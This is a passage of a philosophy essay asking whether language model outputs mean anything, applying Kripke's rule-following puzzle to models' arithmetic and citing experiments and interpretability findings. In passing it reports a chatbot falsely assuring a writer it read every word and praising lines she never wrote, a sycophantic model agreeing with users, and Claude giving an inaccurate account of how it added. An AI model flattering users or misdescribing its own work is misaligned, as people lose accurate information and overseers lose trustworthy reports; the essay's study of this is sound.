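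In most disagreements about meaning, though, the speakers can't make themselves right by speaking. Suppose two historians have read everything a Newtonian physicist wrote. One says that he meant rest mass by "mass", and the other says he meant relativistic mass. Both are sincere and have good grounds, so in Price's imaginary community neither would be at fault. On Gibbard's account, the historians have conflicting plans, and each has to call the other's view false as long as she keeps her own plan. Each can admit that the other has overlooked no evidence and reasoned without error, but she can't say that they are both right. Saying that there is no answer isn't neutral either, since that is a further view about what the physicist meant.

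This leaves little room for faultless disagreement about '+'. Someone who says that it means multiplication in ordinary school arithmetic is almost certainly wrong about the facts concerning pupils and teachers, and their grounds are poor by anyone's standards. Two people could agree on all those facts and still disagree about whether Amélie means addition or a function that differs from it only for numbers larger than any she could reach, but they would translate every sum she ever wrote in the same way.

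## Whether a model's outputs mean anything without a speaker's intentions

People who disagree about which function Amélie means by '+' usually agree that she means something by it. With a language model, even that is in dispute. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and gets the output "The capital of France is Paris". The natural ascription is:

The output "The capital of France is Paris" means that the capital of France is Paris.

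The ascription "The output means that the capital of France is Paris" passes Wright's two tests for truth-aptness. It has the right grammar, since we can say "The output doesn't mean that" or "If the output means that, it is true". There are also standards for using it, because other users would correct anyone who said that the output meant that Lyon was the capital. But passing these tests doesn't make the ascription true, and even a philosopher who thinks the output is meaningless needs it to be truth-apt in order to call it false. Under the disquotational schema, the ascription is true if and only if the output means that the capital of France is Paris, so the schema can't settle whether the output means this.

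The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" has a meaning in English. The dispute is about whether a model's output of those words on a particular occasion has one too, which is a separate question from whether the model itself meant anything. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, illustrate the difference with a story about a doctor who wants a nurse to give Mary, in Room 9, her medicine at six o'clock. It is five, but his watch stopped at four, so he points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, so the nurse gives the medicine to Jane at seven, and can fairly say that she followed his instructions. His words were about Jane and seven o'clock, although he meant Mary and six. Philosophers call the first semantic meaning and the second speaker meaning. The claim that the model's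 output means that the capital of France is Paris concerns semantic meaning, so it could be true even if the model meant nothing.

### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it is false:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever or whatever produced it had the right communicative intentions and related attitudes.
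2. Language models have no such intentions or attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

The first premise comes from the work of Paul Grice. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, sets out Grice's 1957 analysis of what it is for a speaker to mean something. The speaker must intend the hearers to form a belief, to recognise this intention, and to form the belief partly because they recognise it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require less. Sita, the speaker in their examples, needn't have any thoughts about communication, as long as a thought about bats leads her to say "bat".

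In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first example, Sita mistakes a sports bat in a window for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and naturally takes her to be talking about sports equipment. They expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If that is right, her intention determined which meaning "bat" had, even though her hearers had good reason to choose the other one.

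Their next example is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them, which makes four readings. Most people will picture Maya in her own glasses, but someone who knows that Sita needs her red glasses to see that far will picture Sita wearing them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention can determine which reading is correct, so if a model produced these sentences, there would be no fact about what they meant.

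So far the argument covers only words that are ambiguous or depend on context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend it to all words, starting with the sentence "There is something in the boot". In British English this may be about the luggage space of a car, while in Canadian English it is about footwear. Sita's intention determines which kind of English she is speaking, but only within limits. Among Canadians in Toronto, she can't use "boot" for part of a car, because she has no reason to expect them to understand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that every word is like "boot" in this way, because marks and sounds have no meaning of their own and conventions are arbitrary. In some possible language, the string "The capital of France is Paris" is about fish. Something has to connect the string with English, and they think the producer's beliefs and intentions do this.

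They are right that something must make the connection, but it doesn't follow that the connection must be made in the producer's mind. Intentions also have content, and Kripke's sceptic can question the content of Sita's thought just as he questioned Jones's thoughts of addition. This doesn't refute the first premise, but it means that appealing to intentions explains the meaning of words only by assuming the meaning of thoughts.

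### What goes on inside a model

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support their second premise with facts about how models work. A model first breaks text into pieces, commonly chosen by how often they occur. For English, these will probably include "ee" and "ea" but not "aa". Many pieces are not words, so the model starts without any record of which parts of the text have a meaning. Each piece gets a number, and "bat" gets the same number whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. Engineers can also train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the network indicates whether its numbers stand for words.

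They then compare a model with Sita when somebody asks her how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She knows which places the names stand for, remembers that the F train runs from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street, and says so because she wants to answer the question. They say the model has no memories of these places, only statistics about pieces of text, and it chooses among the likely pieces partly at random.

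The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of the process. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) explains that older systems represented "bank" by the same list of numbers wherever it occurred, but current ones adjust the list to fit the surrounding words. A model can therefore represent the two kinds of bat differently. The comparison with Sita also comes close to what *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls the redescription fallacy, which is to infer from a system's training on text prediction that predicting text is all it does. The training objective shaped the model, but it doesn't fully describe what the model can do.

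Stone and Stojnić give a better argument for the same premise. After the first stage of training, developers tune a chatbot to produce text that human raters would prefer, and the scores attach to strings of words, not to what they convey. Suppose a user writes, "Which is right, P or Q? I think it's P." A chatbot tuned to agree with people might answer "Yes, it's P" when P is right, but "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right. It includes the "yes" in both cases because raters like it. An intention also commits a person to a course of action and rules out some later choices, and Stone and Stojnić see no clear sign of such commitment in a system that keeps choosing the highest-scoring text.

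### Meaning by pretence

Anyone who holds that the outputs are meaningless has to explain why they seem meaningful and how people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye borrow an example from Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like a sentence. If the trail looks like "A bat is stuck in the window", a reader will automatically take it to be about either the animal or the sports equipment. In effect, the reader pretends that a competent speaker of English wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call meaning that people assign in this way ersatz meaning.

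They think we do the same with chatbots. A user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the output is "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." She takes "bat" to stand for the animal, since otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. In their view, she has picked the interpretation most likely to teach her something, and she may gain knowledge as a result, but she hasn't understood the output correctly, because there was nothing to understand. Mallory, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, gives a similar account, on which the outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe.

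False outputs are a harder test for the pretence view. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić describe how its outputs included assurances that it was reading every word and praise for lines she had never written. They argue that we can't call these outputs false without giving them a meaning. A defender of pretence can reply that they are false under the pretence that a speaker of English wrote them. That seems fair, but the defender then has to explain why Guinzburg should pretend this and not something else. If she could choose whichever interpretation gave her the most true beliefs, she could have reinterpreted the invented quotations so that they were true. Something has to hold her to the ordinary English meanings of the words. Once it does, the ersatz meaning of an output is hard to distinguish from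 the public meaning that other philosophers say it really has.

### Words with a history

Several replies to the first premise start from the idea that words keep their meaning when a new person or system uses them. Grindrod points out that linguistic meaning, unlike the meaning of a perception or a thought, depends on a language that already exists. A system could therefore produce meaningful words even if it failed every test for having thoughts.

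Kripke's work on names suggests how a model's words could refer to things. In an example of Mandelkern and Linzen's, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so everything she believes about Peano is wrong, but she has still said something false about *Peano*, because her use of the name goes back through the website and earlier users to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's words can have the same kind of history, because it learned them from texts whose writers used "Peano" for Peano and "Paris" for Paris.

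Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Kripke required an intention at each link in the chain. A person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor, because she doesn't intend to use the name as others did. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, and that they know of no clear argument that models can't have it. In a 2025 paper, Steffen Koch argues that models don't need it. On his view, the intention only has to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and a model's design does this because its makers built it to use words as its training texts do. According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp goes further, holding that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on what a name refers to.

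The aardvark example supports Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument less than they suppose. The aardvark's owner breaks the chain by deciding to use the name in a new way. This shows that a contrary intention can stop a name from keeping its reference, but a model without intentions has no contrary intention.

Cappelen and Dever proposed in 2021 that reference requires no attitudes, and that a name a system uses can stand for whatever was the main causal source of the information that came with the name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source, a message telling another Muhammad his credit score would be about the boxer. "Paris" has the same problem. In Leighton's example, a chatbot asked about Paris lists the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. The user explains that he meant Paris, Texas, and the next output mentions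 a replica Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat. "Paris" in the second output plainly shouldn't stand for the French city, so the theory needs a source for each use of a name, not just one for the name.

A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the photocopier has no intentions, and some philosophers think a model's outputs similarly derive their meaning from human texts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves the text, while a model writes new text. They add that if people had used English words in the same patterns but with wildly different meanings, training would have produced exactly the same model, so the model is not sensitive to meaning. That is true, but the photocopier is not sensitive to meaning either. If Carson's words had meant something else, it would have made the same marks and the copy would have meant something else too, so a device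 can pass on meaning without being sensitive to it. Their point that a model writes new text is a better objection, although people understand new sentences made of familiar words in a familiar order every day.

### What the designers intended

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* ties the meaning of a model's outputs to the intentions of the people who made it, rather than to intentions of the model's own. In one example, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and both get messages from their bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. The general intentions of the programmers and staff, together with the form each customer filled in, are enough to determine which one. Similarly, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth because somebody designed it to.

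The essay rejects Koch's account of how a model's words get their reference. It argues that training uses people's writing only as evidence about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without any interest in philosophy. The essay instead emphasizes that the designers set out to make something that would answer questions truly, and succeeded. On this view, a system with the same internal settings that arose by accident, without designers or human texts, would produce no truths. The essay's account of training relies partly on ChatGPT's outputs about how ChatGPT works, which are weak evidence.

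The comparison with the bank is also imperfect. The bank's program has a record of which Samuel each message is for, but Stone and Stojnić point out that a chatbot usually has no such data to put into words. When an output referred to Guinzburg's essays as "those pieces", no designer had decided that the phrase should refer to anything. The designers did intend the outputs to be in English, which helps explain why "The capital of France is Paris" isn't about fish. But they had no intention about whether "bat" meant the animal or the sports equipment in a sentence about a bat stuck in the window.

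### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić think the first premise is false of people, and that we therefore need no special theory for machines. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says by mistake, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." What she said is false, and she loses the point. She didn't intend to say anything about rats or even to use the word, so "rats" had its ordinary meaning without her intending it to.

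Stone and Stojnić draw on psychologists' models of speech to explain which word a speaker uses. When a person wants to express a concept, it activates an entry in her mental store of words, along with the entries for related words. The most active entry is selected, and sometimes it is the wrong one, which is how people come to say "tennis bat". For Stone and Stojnić, the word someone uses is the one whose entry was selected, and the entry is for that word because a chain of users links it to the word's invention. English has two words "racket". The one for sports equipment goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the one for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound.

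They argue that models select words in a similar enough way. During training, occurrences of "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" shift the model's parameters one way, and occurrences near "din" and "banging" shift them another way. When the trained model outputs "racket", the state that produced it can therefore belong to one of the two words with that spelling. This doesn't require the model to take part in the conventions of English, just as a chess program's output counts as a move although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

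This account agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about Sita, who said something false because she selected the word for the animal. It disagrees with them about the quiz. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a speaker's intention is the thought that explains her words, and a thought about cats explains why the contestant said "rats". It seems to follow that she said something true about cats or, if the conventions of English rule that out, that she said nothing, and neither conclusion is right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that conventions determine the meaning when a speaker slips, but they would then have to accept that conventions can give words a meaning that nobody intended.

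Stone and Stojnić treat pronouns in the same way. People find something wrong with "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." The speaker seems to have called Reagan "her", even if she obviously meant Thatcher. They conclude that English has a rule that when the second clause parallels the first, a pronoun in object position refers to the earlier object, whatever the speaker had in mind. On this approach, who is wearing the red glasses depends on how the two sentences are connected. If the second explains how Sita could see so far, "she" is Sita, and if it describes what Sita saw, "she" is Maya. But when the text fits both connections, something else has to determine which one it has. For a human speaker, the obvious candidate is her intention, and Stone and Stojnić don't say what would take its place in a model.

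### An ant, a parrot and a bat

Three cases help to compare these views. The first is the ant's trail, or equally a sentence that wind or waves carve in sand. The second is Grindrod's example of a parrot that has learned to make the sounds of "Nero played while Rome burned". The third is a model that, given no prompt, outputs "A bat is stuck in the window" and stops.

| What gives words their meaning | Ant | Parrot | Model's bat |
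|---|---|---|---|
| The producer's intentions | No meaning | No meaning | No meaning |
| A history of use in a community | No meaning | Some meaning, if repetition is enough | "Bat" has two histories |
| The designers' intentions | No meaning | Some meaning, if its trainer wanted it to inform people | English, but either bat |
| The selection of words | No meaning | Depends on whether it selects words | The word selected, if the model selected one |

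All four views imply that the ant's trail means nothing, so the example gives no particular support to the first premise. The ant has no intentions, but it also has no contact with English, no designer and no store of words.

The parrot is a more awkward case, because if mechanical repetition passes on reference, the bird refers to Nero, which many people will find hard to accept. Stone and Stojnić could reply that it copies one long sound and selects no words. But they also accept that a very simple program would produce meaningful English if it found relevant passages and stitched them together, because the passages keep their history. The parrot's sounds have a history too, so they need to explain why history counts for the program and not for the parrot. Perhaps the reason is that the program works with separate words that it can rearrange.

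The model's internal state may clearly favour one of the two words spelled "bat". If it doesn't, Hattiangadi and Schoubye are probably right that there is no fact about which kind of bat the output is about. But their conclusion that such an output is meaningless goes too far. On either reading, the output is about something stuck in the window, not about the capital of France. An old shop sign reading "BATS" doesn't become meaningless if nobody can find out, or ever settled, whether the shop sold sports equipment or pets. The user's question leaves much less room for doubt about the meaning of "The capital of France is Paris".

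### Whether models have the intentions after all

A few philosophers reject the second premise instead. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions and means what it says. People make sense of chatbots by treating them as having such states, and Cappelen and Dever think this works so reliably that philosophers should hesitate to overrule it. They add that theories of mind and language have been modelled too closely on human beings. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be in a system that we know works so differently from us.

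Invented names provide a more specific argument. When researchers asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure and describe him, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no earlier text used it for him, so the model can't have inherited the reference. Millière and Buckner describe a view on which a system has intentions if attributing them is the most manageable way to explain what it does. On that view, invented names may be evidence that models have intentions. Pepp (2025) suggests that, instead of intentions, a model may need only a more primitive ability to have a particular thing in mind.

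Stone and Stojnić reply with the example of a friend who plays the same game. He wants to describe Paul Barras, another revolutionary, but gets his history wrong and gives the facts about Robespierre. They judge that his text is about Robespierre, and conclude that the name can refer to Robespierre without anyone intending it to. Not everyone will share this judgement, since one could also say that the friend has made false statements about Barras.

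Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning can give models internal states about the world, because it rewards outputs that people judge to be true and not just probable. Models would need such states in order to have intentions about the world. Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly minor stage of training should make this difference, when models were already impressive without it. That isn't a strong objection, since a short stage of training could give a system a new function without making it much more fluent. But a state that represents Paris is not an intention to tell someone about Paris, so Mollo and Millière's argument supports only part of what Cappelen and Dever claim.

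### Whether the answer depends on the theory

Leighton thinks the disagreement comes mostly from theories of meaning rather than facts about models. Followers of Grice hold that meaning requires a speaker's intentions. Others require causal links to the things words stand for, or states whose function is to track those things. Pragmatists such as Price look at the role words play in social practice. These groups can accept the same description of a chatbot and still disagree about whether its outputs mean anything. Leighton recommends starting from what they all accept and adding a requirement only when it helps to explain something.

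Leighton uses Price's distinction between two kinds of representation to describe what all sides accept. "The capital of France is Paris" has a role in reasoning, because people can infer from it that Paris is in France and that Lyon isn't the capital. According to Leighton, a model's output has this role whether or not the model has a mind. Whether the output is also about the world depends on what entitles people to treat it that way. A pragmatist will say it is enough that people can challenge the output, check it and withdraw it when it turns out wrong, while a follower of Grice will still require a speaker's intention.

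Leighton's diagnosis explains why people who agree on how a chatbot works still disagree about its words. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't accept his starting point. They argue that the high and low voltages in an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern as the rule that lets us infer A from "A and B", although the circuit's states don't mean anything. So they hold that "and" in an output means *and* only if the words on either side already express something true or false. Leighton could answer that people draw the inferences, not the model, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that those people are relying on a pretence that the outputs mean something.

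Each theory gives its own verdict, but that doesn't make the theories equally good. Leighton offers evidence against Grice's, such as a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie without thinking about what her parents will recognise. This example doesn't count against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, on which it would be enough that wanting the cookie led her to say the word. The slip in the quiz does count against their view. Anyone who agrees that the contestant said something false about rats while thinking only of cats has a reason to reject the first premise, whatever they believe about machines.

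## Whose use fixes what an output means, and whether a model means addition by '+'

Suppose the café owner asks a chatbot how many apples she needs for Monday and Tuesday together, and the output is "68 + 57 = 115". She can call this false, because '+' in the output means addition and the sum is 125. But suppose the chatbot, like Ruth, never carries. Someone who studied only the chatbot might say that it uses '+' for a different function, which adds each column separately, and that 115 is therefore correct.

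The two remarks don't conflict. The café owner is talking about what '+' means when we read the output as school arithmetic, and the other person is talking about what it would mean if only the model's own use counted. Philosophers call the language of one speaker at one time an idiolect, so the other person's remark is about the model's idiolect. Nunes and Antunes (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Machines of Meaning* when they ask to whom a computer's symbols are meaningful. The words in a book have meaning because of the people who read them. Nunes and Antunes think symbols would be meaningful to a machine only if it learned them by using them to pursue its own goals.

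Horwich, Field and Sellars developed their accounts for human speakers, but we can apply each account to both questions.

| Account | '+' in an output read as school arithmetic | '+' in the model's idiolect |
|---|---|---|
| Horwich | Means addition, because of the law that governs the community's use | Means addition if the same law best explains the model's use |
| Field | Means addition if the reader's "plus" translates the notation | Means addition if "plus" best translates the model's own pattern of use |
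| Sellars | Is a •plus•, because of the rules people hold one another to | Is a •plus• if it does the same job for the model |

The middle column is easy to fill in once something connects the output with school arithmetic, such as the history of the signs or the designers' intentions. The model's own habits make no difference there, so its answers count as wrong when they depart from school arithmetic.

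The right-hand column is harder because Horwich's laws are about which sentences people accept, and printing a sentence isn't the same as accepting it. A model will print "2 + 3 = 6" if a teacher asks for an incorrect sum. Horwich explains acceptance by what a person goes on to do, so the better evidence is what the model later does with a sentence, such as whether it goes from "68 + 57 = 125" to ordering 125 apples. Sellars's account also requires such transitions, along with rules that somebody holds the model to.

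### Whether chatbots follow rules

Janović and Babič use these theories to ask whether a chatbot follows rules. They distinguish three cases. In explicit rule following, a system knows that a rule is the right one and applies it. In implicit rule following, it follows the rule without knowing that it does. In apparent rule following, it only behaves as if it followed the rule, as the Earth "follows" the law of gravity when it orbits the Sun.

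Janović and Babič think chatbots plainly don't follow rules explicitly, but they add that people seldom do either when they speak. The case that chatbots follow rules implicitly is better. For that, Horwich requires only that an ideal law govern the activity, and training on an enormous body of text may have built such a law into the model. For most types of word, Janović and Babič say, one could claim that the meaning in the model's idiolect almost perfectly matches the communal one.

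They hesitate because Horwich considered a further requirement, the ability to correct oneself by acting against one's first inclination. In their view, a chatbot revises an answer only when prompted, and it has no senses or limbs to connect its words with anything else. They conclude that chatbots don't clearly support Horwich's theory or its rivals.

Both reasons for hesitating are weaker than they were. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and they often revise a step without prompting. Many also take images as input and act through other software. Horwich doubted that rule following requires self-correction, but self-correction is still a useful difference between these models and the Earth, which can't get its orbit wrong. If a model gives 115, checks its work and changes the answer to 125, addition explains both the change and the final answer better than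 column-by-column adding does.

### The quus argument applied to a model

A model's training text contains finitely many sums, so some sum is the largest. Kripke's sceptic can suggest that the model's '+' stands for a function that agrees with addition up to that sum and gives 5 beyond it. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) make this argument in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, treating the training data as the model's history of use. They hold that success on any finite set of new examples would not settle which rule the model follows either.

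The sceptic granted, for the sake of argument, that Jones had perfect knowledge of everything he had ever done or thought. A model's developers can come close to having such knowledge of the model, because they can search its training text and read all its parameters. But neither the text nor the parameters contain a list of all possible sums.

It is tempting to conclude that models, unlike people, don't really mean anything in particular by '+'. But the argument applies to people as well:

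1. A model's finite use and finite mechanism don't settle whether it means addition or some quus-like function.
2. Human use and human brains are finite too.
3. So if the first line shows that there is no fact about what a model means, there is none about what people mean either, unless people have something else that settles the matter.

We can call this the parity claim. The most popular candidate for the "something else" is correction by a community. Barman and colleagues say that people in an ongoing practice hold a speaker to a rule, while a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, an unchanging record of judgements about fixed cases. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, makes the stronger claim that only the human receivers of an output enforce its correctness, and that no fact about an isolated system, however capable, could give it a place in the practice.

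The same is true of an isolated person, as Kripke argued with the example of Jones, who had always lived alone. But a chatbot in public use isn't isolated. Human raters score its answers during training, users object to its mistakes, and developers change it as a result. It may also correct a user who thinks that 68 + 57 is 115. Fenoglio would reply that correcting people isn't enough, because a participant must also be open to sanction and bear the consequences of being wrong. That requirement may matter a great deal to who is answerable for an output, but it is much less clear how it could help decide which function a sign stands for.

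Community correction also has the same limit as individual use, because people's corrections so far fit a quus-like function as well as they fit addition. A community can determine whether there is a standard at all, but it can't make addition the standard for people while leaving the standard for models undetermined. The parity claim therefore still holds, at least as an answer to Kripke's sceptic.

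People could mean addition by "+" without every model doing so. Under Kripke's sceptical solution, people say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes aren't bizarre. A model could fail that test, and the difference between it and people would then be in how it answers sums.

### Sums longer than the training examples

Barman and colleagues tested this in several ways. In one set of experiments, they trained six fairly small models on 50,000 sums each, with numbers up to a certain length, and then tested them on longer ones. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives some of the results.

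| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with column positions marked | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

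The last row is the most informative. The researchers gave the model each digit's column but no information about carrying. Its accuracy on the longest numbers rose from zero to about a third, so part of the trouble was probably in lining up the digits, not in adding them. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate these two abilities.

They also say that the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse, which seems wrong, because Kripke's argument doesn't predict that anyone will make a mistake. Even though Jones answers 68 + 57 correctly, the sceptic's challenge is no easier for him to meet. If the models had added perfectly at every length tested, the sceptic would have moved the cut-off past those lengths.

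In another experiment the researchers separated forming a rule from applying it. They took 214 school word problems and gave each a partner with the same structure. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The model had to write a general formula for the first problem, (a − b − c) × d, and then use it on the second, where the right answer is $3,485.

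Ten models took this test, the largest with 70 billion adjustable settings. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did about equally well when they simply solved the second problem, getting 91.6% and 90.2% right. When they had to use their own formulas, they got 86.9% and 72.0% right. Models had more trouble applying correct formulas when the largest number in a problem had 13 digits. Qwen3-32B had written the right formula for 191 problems, and it applied 181 of these correctly to the ordinary numbers but only 90 to the larger ones. The formulas may not have been the obstacle, because when the researchers gave it the same large numbers and asked directly for the answer, it still got only 45.3% of all the problems right.

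The researchers also gave the models a rule for addition, the school method, and asked them to write out every step. The models had to add the last digits and any carry, write down one digit, drop the last digits and repeat. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% for five-digit numbers to 39% for 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to zero. Even among Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit answers, only 24 came with correct steps. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote 0 as the new digit at every step, which would have led to 100000, and then gave the right answer, 96460.

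### What the failures say about meaning

These results show that the models tested were unreliable at long sums and at carrying out written procedures. They don't change what '+' means in the outputs that are read as arithmetic, since the researchers could mark an answer wrong only because '+' meant addition in it.

On Horwich's account, what a model means in its idiolect depends on the law that best explains its use, so the answer may differ between models. After its training, Llama-3.2-1B added 15-digit numbers well but almost never added 16- or 17-digit numbers correctly. Habits tied to particular lengths may explain that behaviour at least as well as addition with some interference. Qwen3-32B wrote correct formulas for most of the word problems and applied them well to ordinary numbers. Its mistakes with 13-digit numbers look more like Jones's mistakes when he multiplies in his head,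 which we don't usually take to show that he means something else by the sign.

In their test, Barman and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning and didn't let any model use other software, though they accept that tools might help. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, point out that a model that must answer at once can do only a limited amount of computation. The same internal machinery may solve harder problems if the model can write more intermediate text. So failing without that text doesn't show that a model lacks the rule, just as failing to add 35-digit numbers at sight doesn't show that Jones never learned to carry.

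A model that can run code may not need to add. It can write a one-line program that returns the exact sum of two 35-digit numbers. This resembles Ruth leaving difficult sums to people who know more arithmetic. If the model also replaces its own answer when the program returns a different one, its overall use of '+' fits addition far beyond the lengths at which it can add unaided. But it has to write the right kind of expression. In Python, 68 + 57 gives 125, but "68" + "57", with quotation marks, joins two pieces of text and gives "6857". A model that converts the text to numbers before adding them distinguishes the two uses of the sign, as someone who understood both would.

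A model can handle more sums by using code, but this doesn't answer the sceptic. The computer running the code has finite memory and can break down, so the problem Kripke found with adding machines applies to it too.

### How a model gets to 95

Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it adds. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic. As Queloz and Beckmann describe the result, the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes. One used stored associations to estimate that the answer was around 92. The other used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

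When someone asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the tracing showed a different method.

The mismatch doesn't show that Claude meant something other than addition. A shopkeeper who adds 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1 and a child who counts on her fingers both mean addition by '+'. Horwich's law describes which sums a speaker accepts, not how she works them out. Once Jones has shown that he can add, other people may accept his sincere word that he is following the rule. But Claude described its own method wrongly even though its answer was right, so we shouldn't rely on such reports to choose between explanations of its use.

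There is no single account of how models add. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), which is about ordinary sums despite its title, reports separate circuits for the different digit positions of an answer. Other researchers have found collections of rough rules that each work for a limited range of numbers. Queloz and Beckmann describe a more general mechanism that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, where a group of 28 neurons helps the model add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is eight months after June, the model in effect adds 8 and 6, gets 14, and converts this to February.

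This last finding matters most for meaning. If one mechanism produces both a model's sums and its answers about calendars, a single law explains the model's use better than a long list of separate habits does. But the mechanism is as finite as a brain, and we still have to describe what it computes.

Queloz and Beckmann also think it is a mistake to infer from a crude rule that a model doesn't understand what it is doing, because several crude rules may combine into a reliable procedure. Neither of Claude's two processes adds numbers on its own, but together they can give the exact answer.

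### Definitions that models state and misapply

A model could print "'+' means addition" and then get sums wrong. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for similar gaps by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it was asked to complete such a poem, it ended the third line with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". It correctly answered, when asked, that the two words don't rhyme.

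The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce an example and 40% of those that asked it to edit one. It was also wrong about 28% of the time when deciding whether something was an example. The researchers report this last rate as 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that 1 would represent guessing. They call the pattern "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great, and argue that no human would combine right and wrong answers in this way.

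An early reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objected that people, too, can define concepts they can't apply, even if the gap is smaller, and that the doubling makes the figures look worse. The first objection matters because Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes they thought people wouldn't make but didn't measure how people did on the same tasks. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

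Queloz and Beckmann think there is something behind the model's appearance of understanding. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the error, but we can't tell from its behaviour alone why it wrote the bad line. It might have lacked any mechanism for writing rhymes, or had a good one that other processes overrode.

The third answer in the rhyme example matters most for the question of meaning. If GPT-4o used "ABAB" for some other scheme, its line might have been correct, just as 28 might be correct for Ruth if '+' were her sign for adding columns separately. But the model wrote that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, and its own definition required a rhyme. The simplest explanation is that it used the term in the ordinary way and wrote a line that didn't fit the scheme.

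That explanation isn't always available. Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce examples of a concept and then, in a separate query, to label each one as an example or not. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, scored 0.03. When a model's examples and its labels agree little better than chance, there may be no single law that explains its use of the word. On Horwich's theory, the word would then have no definite meaning in the model's idiolect, though it would keep its ordinary meaning when the output is read as English.

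### A sum with only 12,769 cases

Much of the trouble with '+' comes from its infinitely many cases, so it helps to look at addition modulo 113, which has only finitely many. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. For example, 68 + 57 is 12, because 125 is 12 more than 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and a computer can check a small network's answer to every one.

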